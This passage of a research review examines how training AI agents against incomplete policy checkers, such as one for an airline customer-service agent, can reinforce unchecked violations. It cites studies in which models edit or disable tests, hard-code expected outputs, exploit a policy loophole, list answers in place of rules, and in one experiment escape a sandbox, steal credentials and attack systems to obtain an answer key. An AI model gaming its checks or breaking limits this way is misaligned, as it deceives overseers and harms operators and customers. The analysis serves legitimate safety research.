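A well-known run by Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is hard to classify for another reason. In a τ²-bench airline task, a customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this but allows a change of cabin. According to Anthropic, the model's solution was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights, since the ticket would by then no longer be basic economy. The benchmark expected a refusal and scored this as a failure.

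Borkakoty and colleagues describe this as exploiting a policy loophole, with a result that was technically valid but unintended. On this reading, the airline sells basic economy cheaply because the customer gives up the right to change flights. If customers can restore that right at any time by upgrading, the clause restricts them much less. An operator might also worry about an agent that looks for ways around a ban, because the next workaround it finds could do more harm.

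On the other reading, the agent gave good service. The policy's wording permits both steps, the customer pays for the better cabin, and a human clerk might have suggested the same thing. The fault would then lie in the benchmark's answer key, and such keys do omit legitimate solutions. In one run that Cao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 refused to cancel or change a basic economy ticket and offered to make a new booking, which the policy allows. The answer key counted any change to the database as a failure, so the run passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could book.

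The policy's wording seems to favour the second reading of the Opus run, but only the airline could say whether it meant the ban to apply to the ticket as sold or to its cabin at the time of the change. Of the four types, loophole fits best, though under the more generous reading there was no violation. The agent did not misread a fact or skip a look-up and get lucky. Nothing indicates a trained exploit either. One run cannot show that a behaviour has become more frequent, and training on this check would have discouraged the solution, because the check gave it no reward.

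A policy checker might have treated the same run differently. If its rule on basic economy looked up the current cabin before each call and correctly allowed upgrades, it would accept the upgrade and then the flight change, because the ticket would no longer be basic economy. If the airline meant the ban on flight changes to apply to the ticket as sold, the run would be an accepted violation.

### Violations without a known cause

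The counts do show that there is room for exploitation. With r = u as the reward, every passing run that violates the policy gets the full reward of 1. Agents already produce such runs without being trained on that reward, so training could reinforce them without an agent first discovering something new.

These counts don't show whether training on the benchmark's check caused any of the violations, because the researchers tested existing models and did not compare them before and after such training. Violation rates can also change without training. Kang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard, a gate in which a second model reads the conversation and checks each write call against a list. The share of airline write calls that lacked a required look-up was 32.5% with the gate and 25.4% without it.

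Differences between models are no better evidence of exploitation. In the runs that Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined text with a tool call 449 times, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times and o4-mini never did. The benchmark's check ignores this rule for all three, so the check alone cannot explain the difference. The difference more likely arose because the models had learned different formatting habits before anyone gave them an airline policy.

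## Why an unchecked violation costs the agent nothing in training

An argument with four premises predicts that training on a checker's reward will make some accepted violations more common:

1. The reward depends only on task success and on the violations that the checker reports.
2. If two runs at the same task earn the same reward, training reinforces them equally.
3. Some unchecked violations make success more likely.
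4. The agent sometimes commits those violations during training.

The premises about reward and reinforcement follow almost directly from how training works. Whether a violation helps and whether the agent ever tries it are empirical questions, and the answers can differ between clauses of the same policy.

### Four runs at one task

Suppose the agent in the invented airline example makes four attempts at one task. Its checker omits the clauses on compensation and announcements, and its reward is r = u − λv, with λ = 0.5.

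| Run | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the checker covered all six clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and keeps every clause | 1 | +0.375 | +0.5 |
| Succeeds and volunteers compensation | 1 | +0.375 | 0 |
| Succeeds without the customer's confirmation | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Fails and keeps every clause | 0 | −0.625 | −0.5 |

With the four-clause checker, the average reward is 0.625, and the run where the agent volunteers compensation has the same advantage as the run where it follows the whole policy. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation would still leave them equal. A complete checker would have given the run with the volunteered compensation a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of zero.

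The violation does not lower the reward here because it affects neither part of it. If the customer accepted the offer and the agent issued a certificate, the final database would contain a certificate that should not be there, and u would be 0. A designer can also add other terms to the reward, such as a grade from a language model that reads the agent's messages, so whether a violation is penalized depends on the whole reward, not only on the policy checker.

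### Free violations and profitable ones

Equal reinforcement does not by itself make the violation more common, because training reinforces the clean run just as much. What matters is whether runs with the violation earn more on average. Suppose the agent volunteers compensation in 10% of its runs, and the offer sometimes calms a customer who would otherwise end the conversation. The agent succeeds in 80% of the runs with an offer and 60% of the runs without one. (The 80% already allows for runs that fail because the customer accepts.) If the checker reports no violations, the average reward is

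0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62

Runs with an offer then have an average advantage of +0.18, and runs without one have −0.02. In groups of four, both figures are a quarter smaller, because the group's average includes the run itself. Over many groups, training makes the offer more common.

The strength of this pressure is easy to calculate if the offer depends on a single adjustable number in the model, the log-odds of making it. If x is the share of runs with an offer, the average push on that number is

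x(1 − x)(0.8 − 0.6)

This comes to 0.002 when x is 1%, 0.018 when x is 10% and 0.05 when x is 50%. The habit spreads slowly at first, then faster, and slows again once nearly every run contains an offer.

Now suppose that the agent succeeds in 60% of its runs with or without an offer. The average reward is 0.6 and the average advantage is zero in both cases, so training on average neither encourages nor discourages offers. Within individual groups, runs with an offer will still do better or worse by chance, so offers may become more or less frequent, but in no particular direction. If a violation lowers the success rate, training discourages it even though no checker covers it. For example, an agent that cancels tickets without looking up the booking time will fail some tasks in which the customer lies about it, so it can learn to look up the time if enough simulated customers lie.

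The zero holds only if training can adjust the offer separately from the rest of the run. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give an example in which the agent chooses between three complete responses, each with its own score: a success with an offer, a success without one, and a failure, with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. The two successes earn the same reward, but the agent produces the one with an offer more often, so training raises its score faster (at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.06). Offers then make up a growing share of the successes. Their share would shrink if the success without an offer were more common. The example shows that training can favour the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours, though Moya and colleagues don't claim that every neural network behaves this way.

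### When accepted violations take over

Moya and colleagues' main results are more general. They cover a fixed check that either accepts or rejects a response and never rejects a correct one, with the noisy steps of real training replaced by a smooth, exact climb towards higher average reward. In the airline example, "accepted" would mean that the task succeeded and the checker reported nothing. Let p be the share of runs that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted runs that break the policy. Correct runs, which succeed and follow the whole policy, make up p(1 − q) of all runs.

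Proposition 3.1 states when the average reward rises over some stretch of training while the share of correct runs falls. This happens if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the rate at which correct runs are lost because a growing share of accepted runs contain violations, and the right side is the rate at which correct runs are gained because the check accepts more runs overall.

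Suppose training changes only how often the airline agent volunteers compensation, raising it from 10% to 50% of runs. The success rate rises from 62% to 70%, but correct runs fall from 54% to 30%. Now suppose offers rise only to 30% of runs, but the agent also gets better at its job, succeeding in 90% of runs without an offer and 95% of runs with one. Correct runs then rise to 63%, even though violations grow from 13% to 31% of successes. An agent can therefore exploit the gap while its service improves by most measures.

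Proposition 3.2 states when q grows. For each kind of run, there is a direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that kind more probable. Call these directions s_C for correct runs, s_V for accepted violations and s_R for rejected runs. The share of violations grows if and only if

(s_V − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_V − s_C‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term "leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct runs over rejected ones also favour violations over correct runs. For example, becoming more accommodating might make an agent both succeed more often and offer vouchers more readily. Leakage can be negative if, for instance, the agent succeeds more often because it reads the policy more carefully and so offers fewer vouchers.

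The second term is "hack bias". Violations that pass the check contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted runs. This term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with q, so violations can become self-reinforcing.

When offers raise success from 60% to 80% and the agent makes them in 10% of runs, leakage is −0.053 and hack bias is 0.129. The sum is positive, so the share of violations grows. If offers make no difference to success, the terms are −0.1 and 0.1, which cancel. In the example with three complete responses, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the share of violations grows only if they already make up more than half of the successes.

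The condition describes a single moment, and its sign can change as the model changes. Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated choice problem by varying the initial share of errors among accepted responses. When that share started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When it started at 10%, correctness rose together with the reward throughout the recorded period.

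### Whether the agent finds the violation

An agent cannot learn to exploit a gap if it never tries the violation during training. If it volunteers compensation in 1% of its runs, a group of four runs has only a 4% chance of including such an offer, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. But about 40 of every thousand groups of four would include one, so training can still reinforce a rare violation. It probably would not reinforce one that occurs once in a million runs.

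Some models never find an exploit, even one that would earn them a high reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by altering either file so that the test passed. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of their attempts at the peak, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed close to zero.

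Customer-service violations are easier to discover than ways to tamper with a test. The agent only has to skip a look-up or make an unsolicited offer, and existing agents already do such things in some of their successful runs. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the agent sometimes tries the violation for policies in general, though not for every clause.

The effect of a checker's errors depends on their kind as well as their frequency. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums with a checker that gave full reward to any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to sound reasoning, but when it was "python", the model wrote imitation program output with an arbitrary result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracy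 as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases disrupted training even when they went with right answers, and did more damage when they went with wrong ones. Rarer phrases spread if they tended to occur in right answers and died out if they tended to occur in wrong ones. It is surprising that some died out, because every answer with the phrase earned the full reward. One possible explanation is negative leakage, meaning that the model moved away from the style in which the phrase occurred as it learned from its many correct answers.

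Even when a policy violation goes unchecked, the agent must complete the task to earn the reward. Violations that are rare and usually accompany failure will therefore probably disappear during training. The agent could learn to exploit violations that are already fairly common or that tend to accompany success.

The agent must also be able to exploit the gap repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. They cite a study of programming tasks in which weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These extra acceptances inflated the training reward, but they did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected. A missing compensation clause is easier to exploit because the same offer goes unreported in every conversation. A rule that fails only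 for one unusual fare gives the agent little to learn. But the evidence for Gupta and Joshi's conclusion is narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Effort, trade-offs and omitted goals

Economists have studied a related problem with human employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this happens when, and only when, the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort.

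Their Proposition 1 concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. Effort spent on finishing on time is unavailable for courtesy and detail. The best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work up to a point and doesn't mind how that effort is divided, so the homeowner can decide.

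Something similar may hold for an agent under a partial checker. If following the compensation clause doesn't affect the reward, the instruction in the prompt can determine what the agent does. But if breaking the clause raises the success rate, the reward for success works like the bonus for punctuality.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute can require lowering another. The paper proves (Theorem 1) that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to improve something in its objective.

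Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the person's total loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. One example is a recommendation system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then falls below its starting level.

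These theorems assume a trade-off that many policy clauses don't involve. An agent can verify a customer's identity and also refrain from offering compensation, so obeying the unchecked compensation clause doesn't make it harder to obey the checked identity clause. The trade-off is more realistic for look-ups when conversations have a limited number of turns. The theorems also describe optimisation run to completion, whereas developers usually stop training well before that.

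Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economic model to AI agents and allow for goals that the agent has made its own. Each quality of its work has a value w to the designer, and measured qualities also have a weight r in the reward. The agent acts as if the weights were

- a·r + (1 − a)·w for a measured quality
- (1 − a)·w for an unmeasured one

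The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the designer's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. For example, with one measured and one unmeasured quality, w = r = 1 and a = 0.5, the agent gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, while the designer would want an even split. Partly sharing the designer's goals therefore reduces the agent's neglect of the unmeasured quality but does not eliminate it.

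Wang and Huang conclude that such neglect is inevitable, but they assume that all qualities share a fixed amount of effort. Their result applies better to an agent that must use turns on unchecked look-ups than to one that only has to avoid mentioning vouchers.

### What could hold the agent back

The policy is in the prompt, so the agent can read that it must not volunteer compensation, whether or not the checker covers that clause. This text does affect what agents do, as Yao and colleagues found when they deleted it. It can keep the initial rate of violations low and determine what the agent does when either choice earns the same reward. But training also changes how the model responds to its prompt. If ignoring one sentence raises the average reward, training reinforces ignoring it.

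Moya and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to given rules, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt also contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of group-relative training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This was close to a worst case, because before reinforcement learning they had fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that passed the check. A capable agent with a clear policy would start from a much better position.

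Developers have already taught most models to follow instructions, and this habit can prevent exploitation entirely if the agent never tries the violation. That may have happened with the models that did not learn to cheat in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. The habit can also persist when the violation brings no advantage, because the reward then gives the agent no reason to change. It gives less protection once the agent has tried a violation that increases its reward. Some models that had resisted cheating lost that resistance after fine-tuning on data in which only 1.2% of the examples showed cheating.

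Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A common penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose again that offers raise success from 60% to 80%, the agent initially makes them in 10% of runs, and only this choice can change. When reward minus the penalty is highest, the log-odds of an offer are 0.2/β higher than at the start.

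| β | Runs with an offer at the best balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% |

A strong enough penalty can thus block most of the rise. But it would equally hold back a useful new habit, such as double-checking flight dates, if that habit also raised success by 20 points and began at 10%. And if the agent broke a clause in a third of its runs before training, the penalty would tend to keep the rate near a third. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that such a penalty limits how far the rate of accepted errors can move from the reference model's rate, but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

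Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more selective restriction, which holds every omitted attribute at its initial value and lets the rest improve. Any gain in the machine's objective is then a real gain for the person. To apply this to the airline agent, however, a developer would have to know that the checker omitted the compensation clause and measure how often the agent broke it. The developer could not learn either from the checker's verdicts, which are the same for a successful run with an unsolicited offer of compensation as for one without.

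## How far the comparison with unit tests holds

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, so it checks only a sample of the behaviour that the program's specification requires. Similarly, a policy checker encodes only some clauses of an operator policy. When either one supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever passes, including work that meets only the checked requirements.

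A test suite typically tries a requirement on a few inputs, so a program can pass by memorising the right answers for those inputs. A policy checker applies the same clauses to every run and ignores the rest of the policy, so an agent can pass by following only the checked clauses. For example, an airline agent might always verify identity and obtain confirmation, but break an unchecked clause by volunteering compensation whenever that helps.

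Ordinary test suites accept many wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% after researchers expanded the tests 80-fold. In another study they cite, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. These figures measure gaps in the tests, not whether models learn to exploit them.

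### Listing the answers in place of a rule

Some of the best evidence that models exploit gaps in checkers comes from the logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026). Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and says which way each train travels. The prompt asks for a minimal rule that explains the directions by a pattern in the trains' attributes, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". But the checker only tests whether the answer gives the correct direction for each train in the puzzle. A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on, without finding any rule.

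Helff and colleagues tested for such answers by giving every train and car a new name, keeping their colours and other attributes, and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the second. The method needs only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

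| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Of these, in the 250 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| OLMo-3, 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes), GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the answers were plain lists. In others, including one from GPT-5, the model wrote what looked like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, and then named the cars individually.

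Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning on programmatic checks. None of the models they classed as trained without it took any shortcuts, although they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. Such training doesn't always produce shortcuts, since both OLMo-3 models had it and took none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained the same way for longer, took 13. That is consistent with shortcuts emerging as training continues, but 13 in 1,000 is a small number.

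A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check with new names. In the first copy, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the check.

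This is close to the airline agent's situation, because the prompt states a requirement that the check omits and the model cannot alter the check. The main difference is that the model in the puzzle sees every case the checker will use to test its answer, whereas the airline agent is not told which clauses the checker encodes.

### Agents that write code

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how readily trained models exploit tests. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3. They instructed the models to follow the specification, so any model that passed must have violated it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests also contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one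 wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected value. Zhong and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show where this behaviour came from.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle whose test the models could alter. The form of cheating depended on how the model had learned it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and in about 60% of its final answers it changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first seen a few examples of cheating, almost always disabled the test. When the researchers repeated the training without those examples, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), by a second group, used the same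 puzzle and found that training on the test result alone quickly led to exploitation. A reward for resembling demonstrations kept cheating low, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests models for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Its tasks are closer to customer service because they require a sequence of tool calls, and one available shortcut is to skip a verification step. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

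More recent models still differ widely. In 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates over 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the models that cheated least, but its rate was 11%, and the next best model's was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

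It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The UK government's AI Security Institute found no relation between cheating and capability in tests that CyberScoop described in 2026, and its researchers attributed the differences between models to training methods. Gray Swan measured low rates in two developers' newest models, which also suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating.

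### Where a policy checker differs

Coding agents can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, though the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. An airline agent can change reservations but has no access to the checker's files, so it has little opportunity to tamper with the check. This rules out much of the cheating seen in the coding studies.

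Hiding the checker gives less protection against skipped duties. A coding agent can't deliberately match a wrong expected value it has never seen, but an airline agent can break the compensation clause, and get more reward by doing so, without knowing whether the checker covers it. A gate could even help the agent find the gaps. The one Yu and colleagues built names the broken clause in its error message, so an agent trained with it would get feedback on the encoded clauses and none on the others.

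Including the policy in the prompt should make exploitation less likely, but the effect depends on the wording. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on problems with contradictory tests. When told to implement the function according to the specification and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. When a stricter prompt told them to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Operator policies mostly resemble the first prompt, because they state what the agent must do and rarely mention that a checker might reward something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, also describes agents that break an instruction against cheating while referring to it in their reasoning.

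But ImpossibleBench puts more pressure on the model than a coverage gap does. Its tests reject every correct program, so a model that follows the specification always fails, whereas an airline agent can usually complete its task while obeying the compensation clause. Even on ImpossibleBench, some models cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let them stop and ask for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Harder tasks increase cheating. Most of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found were on the harder puzzles, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more on harder versions. For a policy, the risk is therefore greatest where compliance makes the task hard to complete, as when a customer threatens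 to leave unless the agent offers something.

Another difference is that a coding exploit usually leaves a bad result. A program that has memorised the tested inputs gives wrong answers on others, so additional tests can expose it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, models got worse at the real puzzles as they learned to cheat. Many policy violations occur instead in the steps an agent takes to reach the result. An agent that announces a booking too early may still make the correct booking, so further tests of the database won't reveal the early announcement. The agent also stays just as good at making bookings. Exploiting a policy checker is therefore harder to notice and probably easier to sustain.

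Unlike the coding tasks, the simulations include a customer who can put pressure on the agent by demanding a refund or complaining about a confirmation step. This makes the agent more likely to try the violation during training, and the customer's reaction can then affect whether the task succeeds. The coding experiments therefore offer only indirect evidence about the effect of this pressure. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. A customer who asks for a voucher similarly points the agent towards one violation, although the customer doesn't mention a reward. But if the customer persuades the agent to make a forbidden write call, the final-state check will normally fail the run, and training will discourage giving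 in.

Finally, users are more likely to notice bad code than a policy violation. If a repair doesn't work, the bug remains, and a developer has a reason to examine the repair. An airline customer who receives an unsolicited voucher has no reason to complain, and one whose identity the agent failed to verify may never find out. Customers do notice other violations, such as a wrong departure time. This difference affects how long the company goes on using a faulty checker, but not what the agent learns during training, because later users' complaints don't enter the reward.

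These differences make an agent much less likely to sabotage a policy checker than a test suite, but it may well still neglect clauses that the checker doesn't cover. In the invented airline policy, the compensation clause looks most at risk, because it is easy to break and customers may push for compensation. A missing rule against certain cancellations would matter less, because the final-state check would still catch a wrong cancellation. There is little direct evidence so far, though Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models against faulty checkers of authorization policies in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*.

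### Does test gaming spread?

An agent that learns to exploit one gap might also become more willing to break rules elsewhere. There is good evidence that this happens within programming. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had trained on the arithmetic puzzle and gave them HumanEval problems with only some of the tests visible. Another model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had gamed them, for example by copying in the expected values. The share judged to have done so rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the puzzle, the models had mostly learned to disable a test, so they carried over something more general than one trick. Penalties for cheating on the puzzle reduced the share from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

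*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking that did little damage raised their rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking caused serious harm. This is relevant to customer service, where most violations are minor. However, the models learned by imitating examples, and the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the result may overstate the effect of reinforcement learning with an incomplete policy checker.

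The most serious misconduct appeared in an experiment at Anthropic, where Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The researchers chose exploitable environments deliberately, but such environments also occur in practice. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in April 2026, it found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of those in use, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*.

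The same experiment also provides evidence that misconduct does not spread without limit. The model behaved well where no grader was apparent and misconduct would not earn a high score, and Qi and colleagues found no research sabotage or attempts at self-preservation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Khalifa and colleagues describe broader effects in a November 2025 Anthropic study too, where Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users. The type of model also matters, as EleutherAI found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried over a tendency to cheat to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen models did.

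If the exploiting spreads only to other graded tasks, one explanation is that the model learns to pursue whatever it thinks a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the two copies' coding styles differed in the direction of the graders' preferences, the more the model was following the grader. This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the model's tendency to side with other authorities changed much less.

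Højmark and colleagues then changed the documents to say either that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task by any means. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could finish only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders reward.

An airline agent with the same tendency would treat the clauses it expected a grader to check differently from the rest. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may also cheat out of a narrow habit, without considering what the grader rewards. If the airline agent has only learned that offering a voucher early keeps customers talking, that experience gives it little reason to tamper with records or attack other systems. The risk of wider misconduct would be greater if it had learned from many of its training tasks that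 the score matters more than the instructions.

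## What agents do when trained against checkers with gaps

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would train a customer-service agent against a checker that omits one policy clause and count how often the agent breaks that clause before and after training. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found audits of checkers for agents but no training studies. A few experiments come close. The most exact one trained a model to explain a policy's decisions. Others trained agents that act, but measured the effects less completely.

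### A model that explains decisions

Arunkumar and colleagues used authorisation policies, which allow or block an agent's tool calls. Their 4-billion-parameter model received the details of a call, the text of the policy and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences explaining the decision. It made no tool calls itself, so the results show what a model learns to say about a policy and are only indirect evidence of whether an agent would learn to break one.

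In return, the experiment can measure quality exactly. Each tool call has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the strength of the authentication. These can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can compute the policy's decision for every combination and determine which features settled a given case. Suppose a policy blocks any email that carries credentials to a public web domain. The tool, the credentials and the destination together guarantee the block, whatever the other seven features are, but no two of the three are enough. Such a set is called a minimal sufficient reason.

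The true score of an explanation combines precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with recall R, the share of such a reason that the explanation covers. (If there are several reasons, R uses the one it covers best.) The score is

2PR / (P + R)

minus deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven faulty checkers, each with one part of this scorer corrupted. They trained copies of the same model against these checkers for 150 steps each, in groups of eight explanations, and used the exact scorer to record the true score of everything the model wrote.

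### Auditing the checkers without a model

Researchers can test a faulty checker before training a model on it. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of trial explanation, including some that were faithful, some that cited every feature and some that cited only irrelevant features. They scored each with both the exact scorer and the faulty checker.

They used these scores to calculate a selection error, the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, the checker gives the worse one a higher score. A tie counts as half, so a checker that gives every explanation the same score has a selection error of 0.5. They also calculated the average difference between the checker's score and the true score. A checker is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low.

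The same calculation works for the invented airline checker, using the four runs from the earlier example: a clean success, a success with volunteered compensation, a success without the customer's confirmation, and a failure. The four-clause checker gives them 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, while a complete checker would give 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Five of the six pairs differ in true reward. The four-clause checker ranks four of the five correctly and ties on the other, so its selection error is 0.5/5, or 0.1. Its rewards are 0.125 too high on average, which makes it optimistic.

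In the results below, the model's true score before training was 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| Checker | What it scores | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Recall, ignoring precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
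| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Cited features, each misread with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, with 30% probability | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Missing rule | Precision and recall under a policy that lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
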